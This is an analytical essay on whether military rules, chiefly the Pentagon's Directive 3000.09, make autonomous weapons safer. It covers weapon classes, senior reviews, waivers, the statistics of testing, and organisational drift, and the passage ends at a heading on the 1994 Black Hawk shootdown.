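# Whether military doctrine makes autonomous weapons safer

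## What military doctrine and weapon safety mean here

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Armed forces that want these weapons also write rules for them, which require the weapons to work in combat, pass realistic tests and stay under human control. Defenders of the rules expect armies to enforce them because no commander wants a weapon that may hit the wrong target. Critics expect officials to shorten, waive or ignore the rules as soon as a war or a rival puts them under pressure to move quickly.

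In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the main American rule in 2023, sides with the defenders. He writes that the original 2012 version was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. On his account, the rule mostly collects requirements that any weapon already has to meet. The weapon has to work as intended, with few accidents, and troops have to be able to use it lawfully. He argues that the rule therefore puts no undue burden on a military service that wants an autonomous weapon, since the service only has to prove what it would for any other weapon.

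The critics can point to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects, including weapons and tools for surveillance or planning. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, several projects were at an early stage, and the survey does not show that any weapon attacked the wrong target.

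Horowitz and the auditors are also discussing different documents. He defends a directive, while they checked compliance with a memorandum, which is much weaker. Much of the disagreement about whether armed forces obey their own rules depends on which kind of rule people mean.

### Doctrine, directives, rules of engagement and procedures

In the strict sense, doctrine is the official principles and procedures an armed force uses to plan and fight. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, publishes the doctrine that all the services share, and each service adds its own. Doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances call for it. In a broader sense, doctrine also includes binding policy on weapons. The broader sense is more useful for autonomous weapons because the strictest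 requirements for them are in policy.

The Department of Defense's civilian leaders issue its policy directives. The main one on this subject is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved. It binds the services that buy weapons and the commands that use them, and commanders cannot set it aside because they consider the circumstances exceptional. Some autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, which requires approval by three top officials, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Horowitz and Scharre, two of the experts who explain the directive to the public, helped write it, which is worth remembering when reading them. Scharre (2023), who published a commentary on the new text, led the group that drafted the 2012 version.

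Rules of engagement are orders stating when and against whom troops may use force. They reach the operator through the chain of command and bind whoever fires. Commanders with the authority can tighten or loosen them during an operation. The directive requires operators to obey these rules but does not set their content.

Below all this are the unit's procedures, which the Pentagon calls tactics, techniques and procedures. They cover which mode the crew puts the weapon in, what the operator checks, and who has to speak before anyone fires. The services write them and train people in them. They are also the easiest rules to change, since a crew can depart from them during one watch without anyone revising the text.

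Memoranda are hard to place in this scheme because a document's type alone does not determine how binding its rules are. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the responsible-AI guidelines are "a memo" and "not a department instruction", but that the department has signalled that people should follow them. A memorandum can also become more binding later. The Pentagon first set out its ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of February 2020, and the 2023 directive then required autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with them.

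A memorandum can also change procedure quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed one on 28 September 2026 about systems for stopping hostile drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and it gives lawyers ten days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information. It also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The memorandum shortens the checks before fielding, but the department said it does not change the existing rules on operational use.

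The Department of Defense has recently revised its targeting doctrine faster than its directive on autonomous weapons. It issued the directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, in 2012, amended it in May 2017 and reissued it in full only in January 2023, leaving the central sentence about "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" practically unchanged. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes a revision of the joint doctrine on targeting in April 2026, nineteen months after the previous one. The new text describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but in a chapter on the future of targeting, so the passage is probably better read as a forecast than as a procedure anyone must follow today.

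These speeds aren't fixed. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an essay in the online law and policy journal Just Security. Still, if the most binding text is usually the slowest to change, pressure would probably affect memoranda, rules of engagement and unit procedures first. A directive that hasn't changed in five years is therefore weak evidence that practice has stayed the same.

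### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

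Human Rights Watch (2023), in a critical review of the directive, noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator". The change is less worrying than it looks, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The phrase about groups of targets is harder to apply. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model is not semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one at a time, the wording leaves open whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

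The word "intended" also matters, because the definition covers how people mean to use a weapon as well as what the machine can do. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive classifies them as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile is an autonomous weapon if a crew drops those procedures and fires it into a stretch of sea to find a ship on its own.

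The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, shows how far procedure can carry a single machine. Just Security reports that it can fly a whole mission by itself and could plausibly count as autonomous. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who watches and can intervene, which would make it operator-supervised. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, and a unit that works this way has a semi-autonomous weapon. If the unit's orders changed, so that the operator only watched and aborted mistakes, the drone would move up a class with no new hardware. Software that demands a keystroke before every attack would stand in the way, though an update could remove it. (The evidence on how units really fly the Altius is thin: it comes from the manufacturer.)

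On paper, the directive makes combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations, responsible for preventing unapproved autonomous use of weapons that skipped senior review because they were classed as semi-autonomous. Whether anyone would notice such use depends on the unit and can't be determined from the definition.

### Safe, reliable, robust, lawful

Here, a safe weapon is one that produces few unintended engagements and does limited harm when they occur. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also counts collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Engineers also use "safety" to mean protection against mishaps, such as a warhead going off in storage. That older meaning is the important one for nuclear weapons,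 where the feared harm may come from an accident that involves no target.

The directive calls for reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. This is different from the lowest possible risk, which an army could achieve by never firing. Someone has to decide what levels are acceptable, and a department in a hurry could set different ones without changing the directive.

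Reliability is different from safety. A reliable weapon consistently does what its designers built it to do under the conditions they planned for. Since the early 1990s, for example, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to search an area for radar transmitters and dive on any it finds. A drone like this that hit a transmitter in every trial would be highly reliable, but it would also kill an allied crew that switched on its radar inside the search area. A dud missile is unreliable, which may get its users killed, but it doesn't attack anyone by mistake.

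Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions differ from the expected ones, including when an enemy interferes. The directive calls for weapons that function against "adaptive adversaries", and its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, decoys, coding errors and human error. Robustness usually helps safety, since a weapon easily fooled by decoys may also mistake a bus for a truck full of soldiers. But the two can conflict, because a weapon that stops attacking when it loses track of its position is safer but less useful in combat. The directive requires something similar of a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, which must stop or get more input from the operator.

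A safe weapon doesn't guarantee lawfulness, which depends on how people use force. A commander can order an unlawful attack that involves no unintended engagement. A lawful attack can also do terrible harm, because the law of war permits some foreseen civilian deaths if they are not excessive relative to the military gain.

People most often mix up these meanings when they discuss human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Horowitz points out that the directive contains no such requirement. It requires human judgment over the use of force, and a person can exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended American warships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but when missiles come in faster than a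 person can follow, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it fires at them without further approval. Horowitz judges that the Navy has used it safely for decades. If he is right, a weapon can be acceptably safe without anyone approving each target, at least at sea and against incoming missiles.

A person can also approve every target without making the weapon any safer. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and is wrong about four. An operator who has a few seconds for each target, and sees the same picture the software used, catches one of the four errors. The other three wrong attacks go ahead, each with a human approval on record. If the operator trusts the software enough to accept everything, which researchers call automation bias, the approval step catches no errors. It may even do harm if commanders' confidence in it leads them to attack ten times as many targets. Approval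 improves safety only to the extent that it catches errors, and to catch them the operator needs time and some source of information besides the machine.

### Four questions to ask of each case

To tell whether a rule made a particular weapon safer, one needs to know four things about the case.

1. **What did the rule demand?** A test with a pass mark differs from an instruction to take care, and a directive differs from a memo.
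2. **Who could stop the weapon, and to whom did they answer?** A tester whose boss has promised delivery by spring is badly placed to refuse. Even small procedural details count. The counter-drone memorandum that ExecutiveGov describes requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, which makes refusing more work.
3. **What pressure arrived?** It might be losses in a war, a political deadline or fear of a rival. A rule that nobody had a reason to break has not shown much by surviving.
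4. **What happened?** This covers both the rule and the people in front of the weapon, and the answers can differ. A crew can follow every procedure and shoot down the wrong aircraft, and officials can skip a test and get away with it.

An unsafe weapon will often get through a short run of engagements without an accident, so a clean record can mislead. If a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every thousand engagements, and each engagement is independent of the others, it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of making no such error in its first hundred. For a weapon ten times safer, the chance is about 99 per cent, so a hundred engagements without an error do very little to tell the two weapons apart.

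## What the American directive on autonomous weapons requires

Because a short clean record proves little, the Department of Defense tries to collect evidence before a weapon goes to war. Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A soldier launches it towards a valley, where it uses software to search for armoured vehicles and dives on any it recognises. The munition counts as an autonomous weapon because it is assigned a class of target, and nobody selects a particular vehicle or formation. The Army therefore needs a senior review to get it.

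The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles. It also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it therefore does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

### From the design to the first review

From the start, paragraph 1.2 requires the Army to design the munition so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. To keep to the commander's limits on time and area, the munition probably needs a boundary in its navigation software, a clock, and a rule for breaking off or asking for instructions when it reaches either limit. It also needs protection against tampering and hacking. The controls have to make clear which actions the operator performs, which the munition performs, and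 how to switch the munition's functions on and off.

The technology must also be transparent to the people who work with it, and they must be able to audit and explain it. This is a demanding requirement for image-recognition software. The department's five ethical principles for AI also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator can't do that if jamming cuts the radio link to the munition, so the designers would have to build the safeguard into the munition.

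Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit research, prototypes or experiments. That is true of the senior review, which comes later, but the directive as a whole does cover design and testing. Prototypes also count as fielded once a unit puts them to operational use. The Army could therefore fly twenty prototypes over a desert range without senior approval, but it would need that approval to send them to a war.

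The first review comes before formal development, the stage at which the Army commits to a design. It requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who verify seven things.

1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment, given how the Army plans to use the munition.
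2. The munition keeps to the intended time, area and other limits, and otherwise stops or asks an operator.
3. The design and the plan for using it account for risks to things that are not targets, such as a farmer's tractor in the valley.
4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity reduce the probability and consequences of failure.
5. The Army has a plan to test the munition under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, to a standard that fits the harm a wrong attack could do.
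6. It has a plan for following the department's AI principles.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The Department of Defense had five checks at this stage in 2012. It now has seven, having added checks on risks to non-targets and on AI principles. Most of the seven concern the design or a plan, since there is little else to judge at this point. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, legal, testing, AI and other offices, helps the three officials decide.

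### Testing, the second review and later changes

The Army then builds and tests the munition under Section 3 of the directive. Engineers check that the hardware and software meet their requirements. Testers look for faults during developmental testing, and the troops who will use the munition try it under realistic combat conditions during operational testing. The testers must analyse unexpected behaviour, test the munition's defences against hacking, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. All of these requirements still apply if the Army buys the munition through a faster purchasing route.

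It is less clear who checks the Army's testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic tests, but the office approves test plans only for major programmes and others chosen for its oversight. A cheap munition might not fall into either group. The office may also have fewer staff, since *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported a request to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

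Before the Army fields the munition, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. They again verify seven things, and this time plans are not enough. The Army must have demonstrated that the munition's users can exercise appropriate judgment, their training must be adequate, and the controls must be easy to understand. The officials also verify that safety and security features are in place, that tests have assessed the munition under realistic conditions, that its use of AI follows the principles, and that lawyers have completed a full review. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the munition fast enough to correct bad behaviour. The Army also needs a way to monitor changes in the battlefield, the incoming data and how units use the munition.

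A later version needs two new reviews if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. An update that lets the munition attack radar trucks would probably qualify, but a patch that steadies it in high wind probably would not. Many changes fall between these examples, and the directive does not define "substantially" or specify who decides, though a service can ask the working group for advice. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to clarify who determines whether a weapon needs a review.

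Smaller changes still require testing, but the 2023 text gives the testing director more discretion over how much. The 2012 text required testing for every new or revised operating state, meaning a condition the system can be in, while the 2023 text requires "appropriate and tailored" testing as the director orders. The newer text is stricter in one respect, because it requires the Army to watch for battlefield changes that call for new tests, even if nobody has changed the software.

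### What it costs to prove a low error rate

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the munition works and rarely fails. It also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set any itself. If the reviewers decided that the munition may attack the wrong thing in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, the Army would need to work out how many trials it would take to show that.

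To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the testers need enough clean, independent trials that a weapon with an error rate of *p* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through all *n* of them:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To show that the error rate is probably below one in 100, the Army needs 299 clean trials. It needs 2,995 for one in 1,000 and almost 30,000 for one in 10,000. Fifty clean trials would show only that the error rate is probably below 5.8 per cent, or about one in 17, though fifty might seem like a thorough test of an expensive weapon.

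These figures apply only if the weapon makes no errors in testing. If the test plan allows one error, it needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim about an error rate of one in 1,000. Even a munition that errs once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than the standard, has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials and so failing the error-free test. Its programme manager would then have to pay for more trials or, at much lower cost, persuade the reviewers that the error didn't count.

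The Army can save money by flying munitions without warheads and reusing them. It can also run trials in simulation, which the directive encourages for checking later changes, but a simulation contains only what its programmers thought to include. Repeated trials on a real range have a similar weakness, because 3,000 passes over the same thirty vehicles in the same weather are not independent. The true confidence could therefore be far lower than 95 per cent.

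A software update weakens the result because the trials tested the old software. If engineers retrain the munition to stop mistaking combine harvesters for tanks, they may unintentionally change how it classifies buses. Testers can easily replay old recordings through the new software after every update, but the recordings show only what the munition's sensors captured on the paths it flew under the old software. If the Army issued an update every month and wanted 3,000 new trials for each, it would have to run about 100 a day. The directive requires both rapid reprogramming and sufficient confidence, but it doesn't explain how to maintain that confidence while reprogramming quickly.

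An enemy who adapts makes the problem worse, because the calculation assumes that encounters in war resemble those in the tests, and the enemy will look for ones that don't. For example, a certain arrangement of camouflage netting might make the munition mistake a lorry for a tank nine times out of ten, but appear in only one test scene in 10,000. The testers would probably never see it, and the munition could still meet the standard of one in 1,000. Once the enemy discovered the effect, it might put that netting on every lorry in the valley.

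In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could provoke attacks on friendly troops or civilians, because the United States might then lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. The directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries, but the 2023 text describes them as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so someone at the Pentagon has to guess in advance which countermeasures those are.

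### Four exemptions and a waiver

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though the testing requirements still apply to them and so do the rules on legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that select objects and not people as targets;
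- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other vehicles without crews, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

The munition over the valley fits none of these, because it finds its own targets without a person selecting them. But a developer could try to claim the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which the department added in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could be read very broadly, because almost any weapon could count as defensive for a drone deep in enemy territory. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, has an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and comes near enemy tanks. Although tanks usually have people inside, the robot may fight them without senior review as long as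 it doesn't target humans.

The wording supports him. The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases covers only "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks. The one for uncrewed vehicles has neither limit. If the Army mounted its munition on a supply robot and gave an operator an abort button, it could argue that no review was needed. That argument would be strained for a weapon that flies several kilometres to find a target, but the text sets no maximum distance. The Pentagon's purchasing guidance must require programmes to record why they think an exemption applies, so someone could later check the argument.

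The 2023 text also exempts networked defensive weapons that stand away from the base they protect, but only if they are designed to let an operator step in before unacceptable damage occurs. Breaking Defense takes this to mean that such a weapon may keep firing when the network fails and its distant supervisor can see nothing. The text doesn't quite go that far, since a supervisor without a connection can't step in. But a weapon that meets the design requirement in good conditions can still leave its operator unable to intervene when the network fails.

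The 2023 text also drops a 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets by itself after losing communications. This deletion changed less than it seems to, because a drone that does this has an autonomous mode and so must still go to senior review, as it did under the 2012 text.

The waiver is a simpler way to avoid the review. In cases of "urgent military need", any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The 2012 text did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review that formed part of the senior review, but the 2023 text drops that exception. The waiver does not cover the design duties and the testing in Section 3, or a separate paragraph that still requires lawyers to review any weapon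 the services intend to acquire. On paper, then, an urgently needed munition would skip the three senior signatures but still have to be tested. In an emergency, testers might not get the time to run 3,000 trials.

### Judgment and acceptable risk

Officials can interpret the standards generously even when a munition goes through both reviews. The main standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In a separate analysis, the Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that whoever decides to deploy the weapon must first assess the surroundings.

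This flexibility makes sense because autonomy is easier to justify in some weapons than in others. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to look for its target after launch, when nobody can recall it. A commander would still authorise the use of force and a pilot would still fire the missile, much as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. He finds an autonomous tank much harder to justify, because it would meet so many kinds of target and circumstance. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to use well on a "cleaner" battlefield.

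The loitering munition could fall on either side of that line. One commander might send it for ten minutes over a valley that scouts have just found empty of civilians, while another might send it for six hours over a road full of refugees on tractors. Both could say they exercised judgment. The second would know far less about what the munition would encounter, but the directive sets no maximum time or area that would rule the mission out. It leaves those limits to the reviewers, the law of war and the commander's orders.

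In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would spell out more of the standard. Liang reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also write the senior review into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses. A strict reading of the intervention requirement could rule out Horowitz's missile and any munition meant to work without a radio link. Liang described the draft's path through Congress as uncertain.

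The definition of failure leaves similar room for interpretation. In 2023 the directive gained a sentence that accepts some risk and says that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch objects that, for a weapon outside meaningful human control, never engaging might be the right answer. An army that intends to use the weapon can hardly avoid some sentence of this kind, because every weapon has an error rate above zero. But the acceptable rate depends on how widely the weapon is used. At one error per 1,000 encounters, a unit that sends out 100 munitions, each with one encounter, should expect 0.1 wrong attacks, while an army that sends out 50,000 should expect 50. The directive doesn't require officials to set a limit on the total.

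### What is public about the reviews

The public record of the senior review is almost empty, so outsiders can't easily tell how officials apply any of these standards. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. The outlet noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had needed one or that officials had waived it for those that did. In January 2023, days after the Department of Defense declared its commitment to being "a transparent global leader" in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, campaigners asked whether any weapon had gone through the process. An official said he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch.

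The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer does not name any weapon that officials have submitted for review, approved, refused or granted a waiver. It notes that officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is accurate, no munition like the one in the example was in use, though one could have been in development.

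The lack of reviews up to 2019 doesn't show that the directive had no effect. Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. If so, they may have dropped some programmes because of this mistaken belief, before any official had to refuse them. The belief would then have restrained development, but that restraint would weaken as soon as people read the text.

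Congress now gets more information than the public. It has passed three reporting requirements, each in an annual defence act:

- The act for 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to explain the reasons.
- The act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029. According to DefenseScoop (2024), these must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, those with waivers, those under review and those that did not win approval.
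- The act for 2026 requires notice of each waiver. The text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, shows that the notice must describe the weapon, give the rationale and state how long the waiver should last.

The 2026 act also extends the yearly report to waivers of legal review, which matters more now that the 2023 directive no longer prohibits waiving that review. Notices of waivers must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* describes a similar arrangement for the yearly reports. Congress could therefore learn that officials had waived the review for a munition while the public learned little about it. If the reports are complete, though, the committees should at least learn from them whether the reviewers ever refuse anything.

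### A path to approval or a restraint?

Supporters of the directive defend it less as a restraint than as a way to speed up the development of good weapons, partly by making developers deal with safety early, when changes are cheap. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to ask, and that the new version set out the procedure. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new version would give programme managers a green light, because they now knew which criteria they had to satisfy. Horowitz adds that troops should have more trust in a weapon that has passed review.

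Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots when it began, agreed that the directive helps the Pentagon develop autonomous weapons, but she saw this as a problem and told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". A clear approval process helps a bad weapon as much as a good one unless someone in the process is willing to reject it. Horowitz's claim that services "just need to prove" what they would for any weapon also makes the proof sound easier than it is. The burden is heavy if reviewers demand thousands of varied trials, and accepting only fifty would lighten it but provide weaker evidence.

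Human Rights Watch goes further and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control. The directive bans neither. Horowitz replies that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. That is a fair objection to the phrase, but it doesn't answer the demand to ban weapons that target people. He does think it would be harder to show that such weapons work than to show that weapons aimed at ships or planes do.

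The group also criticises the wording of the 2023 text, but its objections are only partly right. It worries that an "unintended engagement" now means force used against the wrong target, when it used to mean force that damaged the wrong thing. A Pentagon official answered that the change was meant to broaden the term. Both versions include unacceptable collateral damage, so the munition's makers would still have to consider a blast that hit a tank and killed the family next to it. The group also objects that "sufficient confidence" has replaced "ensure". The Pentagon's wording is statistically sounder, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never err. But testers can express confidence as a number, and the directive doesn't require them to.

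The American directive already allows officials to approve weapons that choose their own targets, so the Pentagon could let AI choose targets in war without changing the directive. Press reports of June 2026 suggested that Britain might let AI do this too. One of them, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian article mostly about the Pentagon, attributes the claim to the Financial Times in a single sentence. That is too little to tell which weapons Britain has in mind, who would approve them or whether Britain would have to change JSP 936, its Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI.

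## Why armed forces might enforce safety rules or evade them

The American directive leaves many decisions to officials, commanders and crews, so its effect depends on their incentives. If Horowitz is right that it requires little beyond what is required of any other weapon, armed forces should have their own reasons to enforce it. Several scholars of organisations doubt that people keep acting on such reasons in their daily work, even when everyone involved wants to be safe.

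### Reasons to want a safe weapon

The most obvious reason for armed forces to enforce safety rules is that their own troops work close to the weapons. A loitering munition that mistakes an American vehicle for an enemy one can kill American soldiers. The US Army experienced similar errors in 2003, when its Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. But fear of fratricide protects soldiers better than civilians. An army that worries mainly about its own losses will train the munition to recognise military vehicles on its own side long before it addresses the risk to civilian ones, such as a farmer's tractor.

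Commanders also answer for the weapons they release. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He gave permission to fire, and the shooting wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He now argues against letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

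An officer who expects to answer for a mistake has good reason to be wary of a machine he can't question. Accountability can make him careful, but it can't give him a fact he lacks. Ramos took responsibility seriously and had plenty of information, yet his men fired on the wrong people.

Officers may also avoid unpredictable weapons because such weapons waste ammunition. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship before firing because a torpedo fired into empty sea would have been wasted, and that was enough to keep a person choosing the target.

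That reason weakens once a weapon can search for hours. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fires it without a known target will probably waste it. The Israeli Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, and it is useful because nobody needs to know where the radar is. A commander can therefore use the Harpy efficiently without choosing the target himself.

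Armed forces have nonetheless been fairly restrained with supervised weapons. By 2015, at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that could attack incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. Scharre and Horowitz found that forces used them narrowly, to protect occupied bases and vehicles, and kept controllers near enough to switch them off by hand. This fits the view that officers like to keep control, but it also fits the explanation that incoming missiles were the targets the technology of the time could handle.

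### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile and LOCAAS

If American officers distrust weapons that choose their own targets, one would expect them to have got rid of the ones they had, and at first sight they did. In the 1980s the United States had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search an area of sea for ships, but it withdrew the missile in the 1990s. It also developed two loitering weapons, the low-cost autonomous attack system (LOCAAS) for finding tanks and Tacit Rainbow for attacking radars, but deployed neither. It retired a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes, after some years of service.

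Doubts about control could easily explain the Tomahawk's withdrawal. Suppose a missile takes half an hour to reach the place where a patrol plane last saw an enemy warship. At 30 knots, the warship could by then be anywhere within about 28 kilometres of that spot, a circle of roughly 2,400 square kilometres. A missile searching this circle may find a merchant ship first. If nobody can call the missile back, a cautious captain might prefer not to fire it.

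But the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and its navy had been the main potential target for a long-range American anti-ship missile. With so few enemy warships left, the U.S. Navy could have saved money by retiring even a missile that worked perfectly. Scharre and Horowitz record the withdrawal without giving a reason, and its timing fits both explanations. They also note that the latest land-attack Tomahawk, a functionally different weapon, has a communications link that lets operators redirect it in flight. That might reflect a preference for human control, but the link also makes the missile more useful.

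The case of LOCAAS is even harder to interpret. It never entered service, so no crew could come to distrust it in the field, and an experimental weapon has few users to defend its budget. American planners also did not object in principle to munitions that select their own targets. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, the Army's ATACMS missile was meant to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles, each able to search for and attack armoured vehicles. A person chose the group of vehicles, and each submunition picked one. If doubts about control did stop LOCAAS, they were probably about its ability to search for targets when no one had chosen a group for it to attack.

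All four weapons were abandoned, but armed forces abandon many weapons, and the pattern would mean more if someone showed that they abandon human-aimed weapons less often. Among other countries, Israel kept the Harpy and sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, while Russia and China kept torpedo-releasing mines in service. The Harpy may have survived because a radar signal is easier to recognise than a tank. The Tomahawk case does show that a force can give up such a weapon without a directive requiring it, since the directive dates from 2012. But I would put little weight on it as evidence that officers gave the weapon up for safety's sake.

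### How safeguards wear away

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic account of accidents. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one step follows another too quickly for people to step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest. The theory is hard to refute, since even decades of safe operation don't rule out an eventual accident.

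Scott Sagan, a political scientist who applied Perrow's ideas to American nuclear weapons, added self-interest to Perrow's account. Reporting a near miss may damage a commander's career, so the unit has a reason to describe the event as harmless or not report it. The organisation then learns less from its mistakes. Backups can also make people careless, because each person expects somebody else to catch the error.

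Armed forces could loosen a safety rule without anyone hiding anything, through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. The shuttle came back each time, and they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Something similar could happen with a weapon limited to one wrong attack in 1,000 encounters. Testers find two in 1,000, a deployment goes well anyway, and reviewers then use two in 1,000 as their starting point.

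Scott Snook, an Army officer, defined practical drift as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in Leemann, 2011, *Practical drift and writing safety rules*). Such departures are often sensible. According to the course text *Rasmussen and practical drift*, procedures for complex work are always incomplete, so the people doing it sometimes have to deviate from them. Drift becomes dangerous when two units have departed from a rule in different ways and each still expects the other to follow it.

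### The Black Hawk shootdown, 14 April 1994

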